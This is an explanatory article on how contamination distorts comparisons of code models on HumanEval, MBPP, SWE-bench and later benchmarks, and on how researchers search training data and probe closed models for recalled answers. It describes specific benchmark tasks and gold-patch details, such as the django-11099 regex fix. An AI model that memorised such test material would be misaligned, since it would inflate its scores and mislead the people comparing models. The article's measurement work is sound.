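# Comparing code models fairly: contaminated coding benchmarks, fresh tasks and problem variants

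## What a coding benchmark measures and how a comparison becomes unfair

A coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks with an automatic procedure for checking whether a program solves each one. Developers of large language models publish the percentage of tasks their models solve, and researchers and customers use those percentages to rank models. The ranking means little if some models saw the tasks during training, just as exam results mean little if some candidates read the paper in advance. Some models have seen them, because models are trained on vast quantities of public text and code, and most benchmarks are public. Contamination is the presence of test tasks, their answers or close equivalents in a model's training data. A contaminated model can outscore an equally skilled rival, and readers cannot tell why from the percentage alone.

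### How a task is built and graded

In the simplest benchmarks, the model writes short functions. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. For each problem, the model receives the opening line of a function and a docstring, a plain-English description placed inside the code. For example, the function `incr_list` should return a list with every element increased by 1, so `[1, 2, 3]` becomes `[2, 3, 4]`. A single line, `return [i + 1 for i in l]`, solves it.

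The grader then runs the finished function against unit tests, small programs that call it with particular inputs and check what it returns. HumanEval has 7.7 tests per problem on average. Only the function's behavior matters, so solutions written in different ways can all pass. Chen and colleagues preferred this to comparing the answer with a reference solution because many different programs do the same thing. In their trials, incorrect programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did.

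The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves with one attempt at each. Models answer with some randomness, so one attempt per task gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues therefore drew n = 200 answers per task, counted the c correct ones, and estimated the chance that at least one of k answers would pass as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They then averaged this estimate over all tasks. For k = 1 the estimate reduces to c/n, so a task that the model solves in 50 of 200 attempts scores 0.25. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per task and 70.2% with a hundred, so comparing one model's pass@1 with another's best of several attempts is unfair even without contamination.

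Working programmers spend much of their time changing large existing programs. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests this kind of work with tasks drawn from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site that hosts open-source code. Users there report bugs and request features in "issues", and contributors propose code changes in "pull requests". Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix, and discarded any candidate that would not install or in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

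One of them, sphinx-8713, concerns Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. The model gets the issue text and the repository, which is the project's code before the fix. According to the issue, Sphinx formats the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting is on. The model has to produce a patch, a list of lines to remove and add. The reference answer, called the gold patch, is the human-written change that originally fixed the issue. In this case, it makes the faulty function check the setting first and then do what a neighbouring function already did for ordinary parameters.

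The benchmark grades each patch by running tests that the model does not see. Some must change from fail to pass, which shows that the bug is gone. Others passed before the fix and must keep passing, which shows that the patch has broken nothing else. If any of these tests fails, the attempt fails. On sphinx-8713, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained found the right function but rewrote it as though the setting were always on. The patch failed a hidden test that generates documentation with the setting off. In a typical task, the issue is 195 words long, the repository has 438,000 lines and the gold patch has 33 lines. There are about 120 tests, nine of which must go from fail to pass.

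For work on this scale, a model needs a way to search, edit and run files. The harness, or scaffold, is the software around a model that supplies prompts, tools and limits during a test, and it can change the model's score greatly. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of a 500-task subset that software developers had screened for faults, cites GPT-4 scores on another subset that range from 2.7% in an early harness to 28.3% in a later one. The harness can also change which model scores higher. On SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark of the same type, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.7% to 53.4% according to the developers' own figures. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports that Opus 4.6 led by 56.7% to 50.5% when CAIS ran both models in the same plain command-line harness. A common harness is a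 better basis for comparison, but it isn't neutral, because developers optimise their models for some harnesses more than for others, as Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI.

### Four causes of distortion

The plainest cause of an unfair comparison is that a model has already seen the exact tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested for this directly in four base models, which have had only their initial training on raw text. It gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let the model keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to reproduce HumanEval problems in order, including the reference solutions and a typo ("examble"). The paper reports that ERNIE reproduced both the question and the answer in full for 96.3% of HumanEval, compared with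 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

ERNIE had the highest average of the four models over 20 benchmarks, 85.2. With every recited item marked wrong, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest of the four. ERNIE's lead therefore depends on items it had seen, but it is not necessarily the weakest model. The recount is deliberately severe, since a model may well be able to solve a problem it can also recite.

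Deleting the exact text from the training data would not solve the problem, because a model can learn the same answer from other texts. A semantic duplicate is a training item that is worded differently from a test item but teaches its solution, and training on such items is called soft contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Django, a web framework. The hidden tests for one task require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue text does not explicitly call for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter had perhaps arrived around version 4.1, information that appears in Django's release notes. A search of the training data for the task's wording could easily miss a line in a changelog. It is also hard to say where contamination stops, since a programmer who has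 read Django's release notes is, to that extent, a better Django programmer. But knowing the parameter's name in advance helps with this task and is little evidence of how the model would handle another bug.

Developers can also tune a model towards a known public test set without any test item entering the training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes one method. It places benchmark examples and a sample of candidate training documents in the same mathematical space, where nearby points have similar content, and scores each document by how close it is to the examples. A classifier trained on those scores then ranks the whole pool, and the developer trains the model on the top-ranked documents. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) calls this "biased overtraining" on a type of task and treats it as a separate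 source of inflated scores from contamination by particular samples.

The gains are real but may be narrow. Jain, Han and colleagues (2025) tested models on *LiveCodeBench*, a benchmark that keeps adding dated contest problems, and found two groups. Some models did well both there and on HumanEval, while others, mostly open models given further training, did well only on HumanEval. Contest problems differ from HumanEval's, so some gap would be unsurprising, but one would then expect a gap in base and closed models too, and those mostly did well on both. For work on whole repositories, *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites a finding by Shibaev and colleagues that gains from optimising for one coding benchmark carried over to other evaluations only to a limited extent.

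A benchmark is saturated when models solve nearly every task, leaving too few to tell them apart. This can happen even if no model has seen the tasks before. On HumanEval, MiMo-V2.5-Base reached 98.78% and ERNIE 100%, a difference of two problems. Scores can also cluster well below the maximum. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported in May 2026 that leading models were within 30 points of each other on SWE-Bench Pro but spread over 70 points on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. VentureBeat took this as a sign that some mid-tier models had been overperforming on easier and possibly contaminated tasks. However, easier tasks alone could produce much the same pattern, and a model's scores on the two benchmarks aren't enough to determine whether contamination contributed.

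Saturation makes the other distortions worse. When strong models have already solved most of the tasks that can be solved by skill, a few memorized answers can decide how the top models rank. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, and OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

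### Why the later model tends to gain

A model's training cutoff is the date after which no material entered its training data. A model whose cutoff falls before a task first appeared cannot have trained on it. After that, the later the cutoff, the greater the chance of exposure, because people keep publishing copies, discussions and solutions of a public benchmark, and developers have more time to tune towards it. For SWE-bench, exposure began before the benchmark existed. Half the issues in its Verified subset date from 2020 or earlier, with their fixes in public repositories, and Brand and Denain consider it safe to assume that all current and future models have trained on the relevant code. Dates are only a rough guide, though. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base both came out long after HumanEval, but one could reproduce about ten times as much of it as the other.

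Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks and two models would each solve 60% of tasks they had never seen. The older model has seen none of the 500, so it solves 300 and scores 60%. The newer model has seen 100 of them. It solves 90 of those and 60% of the other 400, which is 240, for a total of 330 and a score of 66%. The six-point lead comes entirely from the tasks it had already seen, and the two models would tie on fresh ones. Repeating the test on the old tasks would only make the 66% look more reliable.

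In general, if a model has seen a share e of the tasks, and solves a share s of those and a share u of the rest, it scores es + (1 − e)u. This is higher than its true level u by e(s − u), which is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 in the example. For a given e and s, the gain is larger when u is smaller, so the same exposure raises a weak model's score more than a strong one's.

A benchmark can rank models wrongly even when they have all seen the same tasks. If two models solve 60% and 50% of unseen tasks, and both have seen a fifth of the benchmark and solve 90% of that fifth, they score 66% and 58%. Both scores are too high and the gap has shrunk from ten points to eight, but the better model still leads because the two benefit similarly from what they have seen. Equal exposure does not guarantee similar benefits. If the stronger model gained nothing from exposure and solved 60% of all tasks, while a model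 that solves 55% of unseen tasks solved 90% of the seen fifth, the weaker model would score higher, at 62% to 60%.

Image recognition offers some evidence that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when it inflates their scores. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts how researchers rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by the original procedures and ran a large collection of older and newer models on them. Every model did markedly worse on the new images, but the models that had done better on the old set also did better on the new one. This held even though researchers had had more time to tune the newer models to the old set. The result is reassuring when a whole field tunes its models to one test, but much less so when one model was trained on the answers and its competitor was not.

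### From HumanEval to SWE-Bench Pro

When a benchmark is no longer useful, researchers have usually published another fixed set of problems. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP, another set of short Python problems, a month after HumanEval. *Large Language Models for Code Summarization* (2024) gives MBPP's size. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) kept more than half of its tasks private. The two sets from 2026 appear in *SWE-at-Scale* (2026).

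| Benchmark | Published | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | July 2021 | 164 |
| MBPP | August 2021 | 974 |
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | 2,294 |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 500, all from SWE-bench |
| SWE-Bench Pro | September 2025 | 1,865 (731 public, 858 held out, 276 from commercial code) |
| DeepSWE | 2026 | 113 |
| SWE-Bench ProMax | 2026 | 170 |

Replacement benchmarks quickly stop being useful. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate of leading models on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company withdrew that recommendation too, on 8 July 2026 according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

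## Searching training data for test tasks and their equivalents

When a model's training data is public, anyone can search it for the test tasks. But the data may run to terabytes, and text that reveals an answer may share few words with the test. Researchers therefore usually run fast comparisons over all the data and slower ones only on a short list of candidates.

### From matching words to judging pairs

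The search starts by looking for copies of the test tasks in the training data. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open training dataset, gives a typical recipe. It converts the benchmark text to lower case, standardises the characters, splits the text into words and drops very common ones. An exact match after this clean-up is strong evidence of a copy, but a single changed word prevents one. The recipe therefore searches for 13-grams, which are overlapping runs of 13 consecutive words. It discards runs from boilerplate such as exam instructions, and any that also occur in the part of the benchmark meant for training, so that a match indicates the test items themselves.

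Developers use different rules for what counts as a match. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) flags a document that shares even one 13-gram with a test item. *K2-Horizon* (2026) looks for runs of eight words, gives rare runs more weight than common ones and requires a closer match for short items. Such scans often find very little. In the most affected part of K2-Horizon's data, 0.026% of documents had matches. *Tmax* (2026), which covers training models to work at the command line, found that its task descriptions shared no 13-grams with those of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. But finding no matches does not rule out paraphrased tasks, as *Beyond Rephrasing* acknowledges.

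*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what these scans miss. MBPP problem 297 asks for a function that flattens a nested list, so that `[1, [2, 3], [[4], 5]]` becomes `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]`. The benchmark's reference solution keeps a stack of lists it has yet to process, takes items off the end, then reverses the result. A document in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, contains a function that goes through the list from the front and calls itself whenever it reaches another list. The variable names and the order of the steps differ, and the longest run the two programs share is a few symbols around the check for whether an item is a list. A 13-gram filter would therefore not match them, even though a model that has learned the second program can solve the problem.

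To find pairs like this, the searcher uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its content. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is a·b / (|a||b|). It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. For each test task, the searcher retrieves the training texts with the highest similarity to it.

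High similarity alone is a poor reason to call something contamination. Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, measured this on mathematics problems, using pairs of training and test items that two reviewers had labelled without seeing the similarity scores. On pairs from datasets held back for the final check, the rules performed as follows:

| Rule for flagging a pair | Flagged pairs that were contamination | Contaminated pairs caught |
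|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100% | 7% |
| Exact match or word overlap | 70% | 30% |
| The above, or similarity of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% |
| The above, or similarity of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% |
| Exact match, or a language model's verdict on doubtful pairs | 98% | 98% |

A similarity threshold cannot distinguish a copy from a new problem built on the same template with different numbers. A language model that reads both texts usually can, so the last step is to have one judge the candidates. The right-hand column covers only pairs that the search had put forward, so the true share caught is probably lower. The results also may not carry over to code. Still, a judge clearly has many false matches to reject. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two NVIDIA models, the judge rated only about 3% of the candidate pairs as severe contamination.

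### An earlier search for MBPP and HumanEval

With code, a searcher can also compare the structure of two programs and ignore the names. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, did this when they searched two public datasets, the Pile and the Stack, for the reference solutions of MBPP and HumanEval. They slid a window along the code and gave each stretch a similarity score based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. They kept the 500 closest stretches for each problem, then used Dolos, a plagiarism detector made for education, to compare syntax trees, which represent a program's grammatical structure. They used the higher of the two scores, on a scale up to 100.

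Each measure catches cases that the other misses. One file in the Stack contained a near-copy of an MBPP solution with almost every line turned into a comment. It scored 91 on edit distance and 0 on structure, because comments have no structure to compare. The structural measure can also miss differences in what code does. A function that counts the values in a list that are zero or less scored a perfect 100 against the MBPP solution for counting positive numbers.

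Riddell and colleagues called a problem "seen" if it had a match score of 100. By that standard, the Pile contained solutions to 3.6% of MBPP's problems and 12.2% of HumanEval's. The Stack contained solutions to 20.8% of MBPP's and 18.9% of HumanEval's, even though its makers had already filtered out string matches for both benchmarks. These figures may be too low, because the search covered only part of each dataset and looked for just one of the many correct solutions to each problem. However, false matches like the one above raise the figures.

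The largest StarCoderBase model solved 71.2% of the 104 MBPP problems that appeared in its training data, the Stack, and 33.8% of the rest. People write easy programs most often, so Riddell and colleagues checked whether the 104 problems were easier than the others. They used CodeGen-NL-16B, which was trained on the Pile, where only two of those problems appeared. It solved 11.5% of the 104, compared with 19.6% of MBPP as a whole, so these problems were if anything harder than average. The same check doesn't work for HumanEval because the Stack and the Pile contain mostly the same solutions to its problems.

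StarCoderBase led Pythia-12B, a model trained on the Pile, by 23.8 points on MBPP. When Riddell and colleagues removed every problem with a match above 80, the lead fell to 13.9 points, but the ranking of the models did not change. However, they removed different problems for each model, depending on its training data, so the two final scores come from different tests. It would be fairer to drop a problem for both models if it appears in either one's training data.

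### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched far more text and counted any semantic duplicate, including a more general problem with the same algorithm. They embedded a 1% sample of the text from Olmo 3's pretraining (the long first stage of training) and all the data from its later post-training stages, about 260 GB in total. For each test problem, a Gemini model judged 100 texts from the most similar 0.1% of each of five datasets. A stronger Gemini model then rechecked the pairs the first had accepted.

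Researchers found at least one semantic duplicate in training data for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the problems in a test set from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Checking only the single most similar text for each Codeforces problem would have found duplicates for just 28.4% of them.

Standard filters would have removed very few of the pairs they confirmed:

| Filter | Codeforces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
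|---|---|---|
| Shared 50-character string (GPT-4's method) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Shared 13-gram (GPT-3's method) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's own method | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's method | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The test slightly understates how well the filters work. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers had already removed n-gram matches from the data for midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, so some of the duplicates that are easy to catch were gone before the search began. But that can hardly explain a figure as low as 0.57%. The figure is so low because most MBPP duplicates don't repeat the benchmark's wording.

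Spiesberger and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with their own labels on 190 pairs. The judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task. When the training problem was a more general version of the test problem, it missed 30.4% of the Codeforces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates.

They describe their prevalence figures as lower bounds, because the judge missed some duplicates and the search left out 99% of the pretraining text and everything below the similarity cut-off. False matches would inflate the figures. With hundreds of candidates per problem, an error rate of a few per cent could produce a false match for nearly every problem, which is a reason for the second judge. This is a minor concern for MBPP, because about 40% of the sampled candidates turned out to be duplicates, far more than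 errors of that size could explain. It is a greater concern for Codeforces, where duplicates are rarer. The first judge accepted none of the hand-labelled pairs that were unrelated or only shared a technique, which is reassuring, but there were only 23 pairs of each kind.

The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's post-training data. Olmo 3's developers had reported scores on ZebraLogic and have since fixed the error.

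### What training on duplicates does to scores

Finding duplicates does not show that they raise a score. To measure their effect, Spiesberger and colleagues used the coding benchmark MBPP and two non-coding benchmarks, ZebraLogic and the murder mysteries of MuSR, in which the model reads a story and names the killer. They split each benchmark in half, trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items of both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark to see whether what it had learned carried over. For MBPP, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the semantic duplicates by rewording the tasks and devising different Python solutions that passed the tests. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with ranges covering several ways of making semantic duplicates.

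| Benchmark and related benchmark | Trained on | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (HumanEval) | exact duplicates | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | exact duplicates | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | semantic duplicates | +19.7 to +21.5 | +20.0 to +21.9 | 0 to +1.5 |
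| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | exact duplicates | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | semantic duplicates | −8.9 to +2.3 | −8.5 to −0.1 | −0.8 to +0.6 |

On code, exact copies mostly taught the model the problems it had seen. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* reports a similar result for mathematics, where small models pretrained on copies of a test set improved by memorising rather than generalising. Semantic duplicates of MBPP helped less than exact copies with the seen problems but about as much with the unseen ones. Because the samples are small, each MBPP score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the 2.4-point gain could easily be noise and the 7.2-point gain is not much more certain.

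Training on texts that were similar to the test items but not duplicates did little to improve MBPP or MuSR scores and lowered the ZebraLogic score by 14 points, so similarity of topic alone does not explain the gains. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret, however, because the model had already trained on about half of the "unseen" puzzles.

Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow if it extends to other items in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. MuSR fits this description best, but its control, TrueDetective, is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, where guessing gives about 24%, and a test that a model can barely do may fail to register a real improvement in reasoning. ARC-Challenge, the control for the logic puzzles, is a poor match because it consists of science questions. HumanEval is the control most similar to its benchmark, MBPP, and the only one on which the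 score rose, from 55.3% to 67.0%. An earlier version of the study on a co-author's web page, *soft contamination*, suggests that the rewritten MBPP material was varied enough to require some generalisation. If so, the model had become somewhat better at writing short Python functions. The evidence for shallow gains therefore comes from MuSR's stories, and the experiment gives little support for them in code.

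The same caution applies to the study's estimate of the effect of realistic contamination. From the MBPP search, Spiesberger and colleagues calculated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of a given test item (40% of the 0.1% of examples most similar to it). They then mixed duplicates of half the MuSR mysteries into 10,000 ordinary training examples, at that rate for each mystery. Accuracy on the other half was higher than after training on clean data, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. For Olmo 3, the gap appeared only late in training, partly because the clean model's accuracy fell.

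The often-quoted effect of 10 to 11 points was measured on murder mysteries from MuSR, using a rate of duplicates taken from simple coding problems. The study had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data it searched, and it did not run the equivalent experiment on code. The models were also small, with at most nine billion parameters, and were trained on the same examples up to ten times. A leading model might learn more from a single exposure, or have less left to gain.

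### When practice becomes a distortion

Some of the duplicates look like leaks. In one Codeforces problem, Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes of different tastiness, and an item in Olmo 3's post-training data has the same players, cakes and numerical limits. Other duplicates look more like ordinary teaching material. The task in MBPP problem 125 is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its "duplicate" is a standard textbook exercise, finding the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. Using that exercise to solve problem 125 requires treating each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, and most people would call it skill if a human programmer saw that.

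The second type is common. In a classification of the confirmed pairs, 63.2% of those for Codeforces and 42.9% of those for MBPP had the same algorithm but a different problem statement. Xin's reviewers, by contrast, treated a problem with the same template but different numbers as a separate problem, and counted its removal as a mistake. Under a rule like that, the shares of 100% and 76% would probably be much lower. Many duplicates need not come from the benchmark, because people keep writing the same simple programs. For example, one match for MBPP's sphere-volume problem is more likely to be homework than a leaked answer. It is a one-line C function that divides 4 by 3 as integers, gets 1, and so returns a volume that is a quarter too small.

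Whether training on such material distorts a score depends on what the score is meant to measure. If a buyer wants a model to write routine Python functions, the model should have been trained on them. Spiesberger and colleagues consider a version of this argument, that developers may reasonably aim to train on every common task. They reply that readers should then know that the test no longer measures performance on unfamiliar problems. That seems right, particularly when two models have had different amounts of such training.

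They recommend also reporting results on a related benchmark where models score well above chance. If a newer model beats an older one on both benchmarks, its advantage is less likely to be specific to the main one. Removing the suspect tasks is less practical. It can work for exact copies, but removing every task with a semantic duplicate would leave nothing of MBPP. Another option is to rewrite the test problems, which a later section covers.

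### Models with secret training data

Outsiders can't run any of these searches when a developer keeps its training data secret, as the makers of most leading models do. Downloading a model doesn't reveal its training data. Spiesberger and colleagues could train the Qwen models but couldn't inspect the data used to train them earlier. Outsiders have to rely on the developer's own account of its filtering. In the nine model reports that Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed, every method described in any detail compares strings. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentions a check for meaning, and it doesn't explain how the check works.

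When developers keep training data secret, outsiders can only test the model itself, for instance by checking whether it can recite benchmark answers. Such tests are likely to miss soft contamination, since a model can learn how to flatten a list without seeing MBPP's wording. The secrecy also makes open models look worse than they are. Olmo 3's contamination is known because its developers published the data, and there is no reason to assume that closed models have less.

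## Testing closed models for recall of benchmark answers

Anyone who can send prompts to a closed model can test it for recall of benchmark answers by giving it too little information to solve a task and checking its reply for details of the answer. A correct detail is stronger evidence of recall when it is harder to guess. Any programmer might guess that a bug in Django's login checks lies in the code that handles logins, but would be unlikely to guess the exact wording of a comment. The best safeguard is to ask the same questions about tasks too recent to be in the model's training data, which shows how often an informed guess succeeds. Several of the published tests lack this control.

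### Naming the file and rewriting the code

Asking a model where a bug is provides the weakest evidence. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models the name of a project and the text of an issue, but none of the project's code. They asked each model to name the file that needed changing and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched a file in the gold patch. As a control, they asked the same question about other sets of tasks. The last column leaves out tasks whose issue text contains a file path or an import statement.

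| Set of tasks | Tasks | Correct, range over ten models | OpenAI's o3 | o3, no path in the issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 60–76% | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 57–71% | 69% | 63% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 217 | 43–59% | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 245 | 46–56% | 55% | 47% |

The paper's abstract gives the best score on other projects as 53%, but its chart shows 56% for Claude 4 Opus. Either way, the models did much better on SWE-bench. Liang and colleagues infer that models remember particular tasks and also know SWE-bench's 12 projects unusually well. The third row fits memory of particular tasks better than knowledge of the projects, because the models did hardly better on newer issues from those same projects than on projects outside the benchmark.

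Other explanations don't involve memory of the tasks. The developers who screened SWE-bench Verified dropped tasks with vague descriptions, and a clear description makes the file easier to name. Newer issues may concern files that didn't exist when the model was trained. The set of outside projects includes PyTorch, which is very large. Liang and colleagues compare file counts for some of their sets, but not for this one. An experienced Django contributor could also name many of these files.

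In the second test, the models received the issue and the relevant file, with every function that the gold patch changes removed, and had to write those functions. The score is the share of five-token sequences in the model's output that also occur in the fixed code (a token is a word or part of a word). Claude 4 Opus scored 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on other projects. The OpenAI models scored much lower, down to 3.6% for o3-mini.

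However, a fix usually changes only a few lines of a function, so a model could score well by remembering the function from before the fix. Liang and colleagues therefore also compared the output with the buggy version. On SWE-bench Verified, the output was closer to the fixed version, but only by a few percentage points. On newer issues, most models' output was closer to the buggy version. The models seem to remember the projects' code in general better than they remember the fixes.

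In the third test, the model saw only the code just before the changed lines, with no issue text. A task counted as recalled if the model reproduced at least one changed passage exactly. The rate ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus. This is better evidence, because nothing in the prompt describes a bug. But some of the changes are very short, and a good programmer might write the same line given only the preceding code. Liang and colleagues ran this test only on SWE-bench Verified, so nobody knows how often the models would have guessed correctly on unseen tasks.

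### Giving hints in stages

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, had human experts question the model. The experts split each issue text in SWE-bench Verified into pieces and ordered them from broad to specific. The model first saw the task's ID and a few of the pieces, without access to the project's code, the gold patch or the tests. After each round, the experts checked the model's answer for task-specific content that the prompt had not yet revealed, then either showed the model another piece or asked it to be more concrete.

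Each task received one of four grades based on what the model recalled: nothing useful, the name of an affected file or symbol (such as a function), the logic of the repair, or actual content of the patch or tests. Every model tested recalled something useful for more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled patch or test content for more than 18%.

The 65% is weaker evidence of recall than it seems because it includes tasks for which a model produced only a file or symbol name. Liang's models could name the file from the issue text alone for 60% to 76% of the same tasks and about half the tasks from other projects. Chen and colleagues describe no control with unseen tasks, so ordinary familiarity with the projects might account for much of the 65%. The 18% is harder to explain this way, but a small fix can follow almost directly from a detailed issue, and the model had read much of it by the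 later rounds.

### Questioning by another model

OpenAI automated this kind of questioning for its February 2026 analysis of SWE-bench Verified. It gave GPT-5 each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and had it spend 15 turns trying to draw that information out of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 could change the instructions, the question and the opening words of the tested model's reply, and it adapted its approach based on earlier answers.

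After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information the reply contained, from "none" to "strong". Because GPT-5 knew the answers and could give them away in its questions, a second judge checked that it had not leaked too much in the strong cases. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the examples they published.

The most convincing example comes from Gemini, which was given only the task ID django-11099 and asked for the task text and the patch. No model could work out either from the ID, but Gemini described the bug, in which Django accepts usernames that end in a line break, and produced the one-line corrections to two regular expressions, with the correct file and line numbers.

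The Claude example is weaker evidence of answer recall than it looks. Asked about an issue in Astropy, an astronomy library, Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and the four lines of code beneath it word for word. But the gold patch only deletes those lines, so Opus had recalled old code that every model can read in the repository when it attempts the task. The question had also described what the fix was meant to stop.

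GPT-5.2 received the ID of another Django task and part of its description, which concerned an unnecessary database query when the username is missing. It reproduced the right method and the new check, `if username is None or password is None`. OpenAI describes this as the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the check too early. In the real fix, Django first looks for the login name under whatever field the site uses, such as an email address. GPT-5.2's version would return before that lookup and reject some valid users.

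*Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) had a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, solve each of these three tasks in five separate sessions. Song reasons that a model repeats a memorised answer but varies one it works out. The five answers were identical for each of the two Django tasks but differed for the Astropy task. The Django patches also fitted the project's files although the model had seen only the issue text, which suggests memory. However, the study covers only nine tasks, and very short fixes leave little room for variation whether or not the model has memorised them.

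OpenAI's probe shows that all three models had seen at least some of the tasks or their solutions. OpenAI published examples but no rate, so the results don't show how much of the benchmark each model had seen or whether one had seen more than another. When OpenAI ran the same procedure on SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word.

### A statistical test for exposure

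*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether a model has seen the fix that solves a benchmark task, without asking the model for it. Training sets usually include recent snapshots, which are copies of a project's files at a certain date. If a project was in the training data and the fix was still in its code at the training cutoff, the model has probably seen the fix. BenchChecker tests these two conditions separately.

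For the first, it looks for words that are hard to guess but that a model trained on the project may have memorized. It searches the project for repeated patterns: copied code, duplicated comments and names that often occur together. From these patterns it picks words that are rare in other projects and that a small language model predicts poorly from the preceding code. For example, if a project often uses the names `getOptions` and `enableTypeCheck` together, the tester can show the closed model the code leading up to the second name and check whether the model outputs that name. Each query allows many attempts, and one exact match counts as a hit.

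Some hits will be luck, so BenchChecker compares their number with a baseline P₀, the hit rate on projects the model has never seen. The p-value is the probability of getting at least k hits in n queries at that rate:

p = Σ C(n, i) P₀ⁱ (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n.

With a baseline of 10% and 20 queries, a tester would expect two hits by chance. The probability of six or more is about 0.011, so six hits would be strong evidence that the model knows the project. With a baseline of 20%, the same six hits give a p-value of about 0.20 and mean very little. In their trials, Wu and colleagues found that a baseline of about 8% worked best for Python and 20% for Java, where code is more predictable. They estimate a separate baseline for each closed model, using projects newer than its cutoff. The formula also assumes that queries are independent, but snippets from one project often resemble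 each other. BenchChecker removes near-duplicates, but any remaining dependence makes the p-value too small.

In the second stage, which does not involve the model, BenchChecker strips comments and formatting from the code that the gold patch added and looks for matching code in the project's last snapshot before the cutoff. If the comparison is inconclusive, it puts the snapshot's version of the code into the buggy program and runs the task's tests. If they pass, the snapshot contains an equivalent fix.

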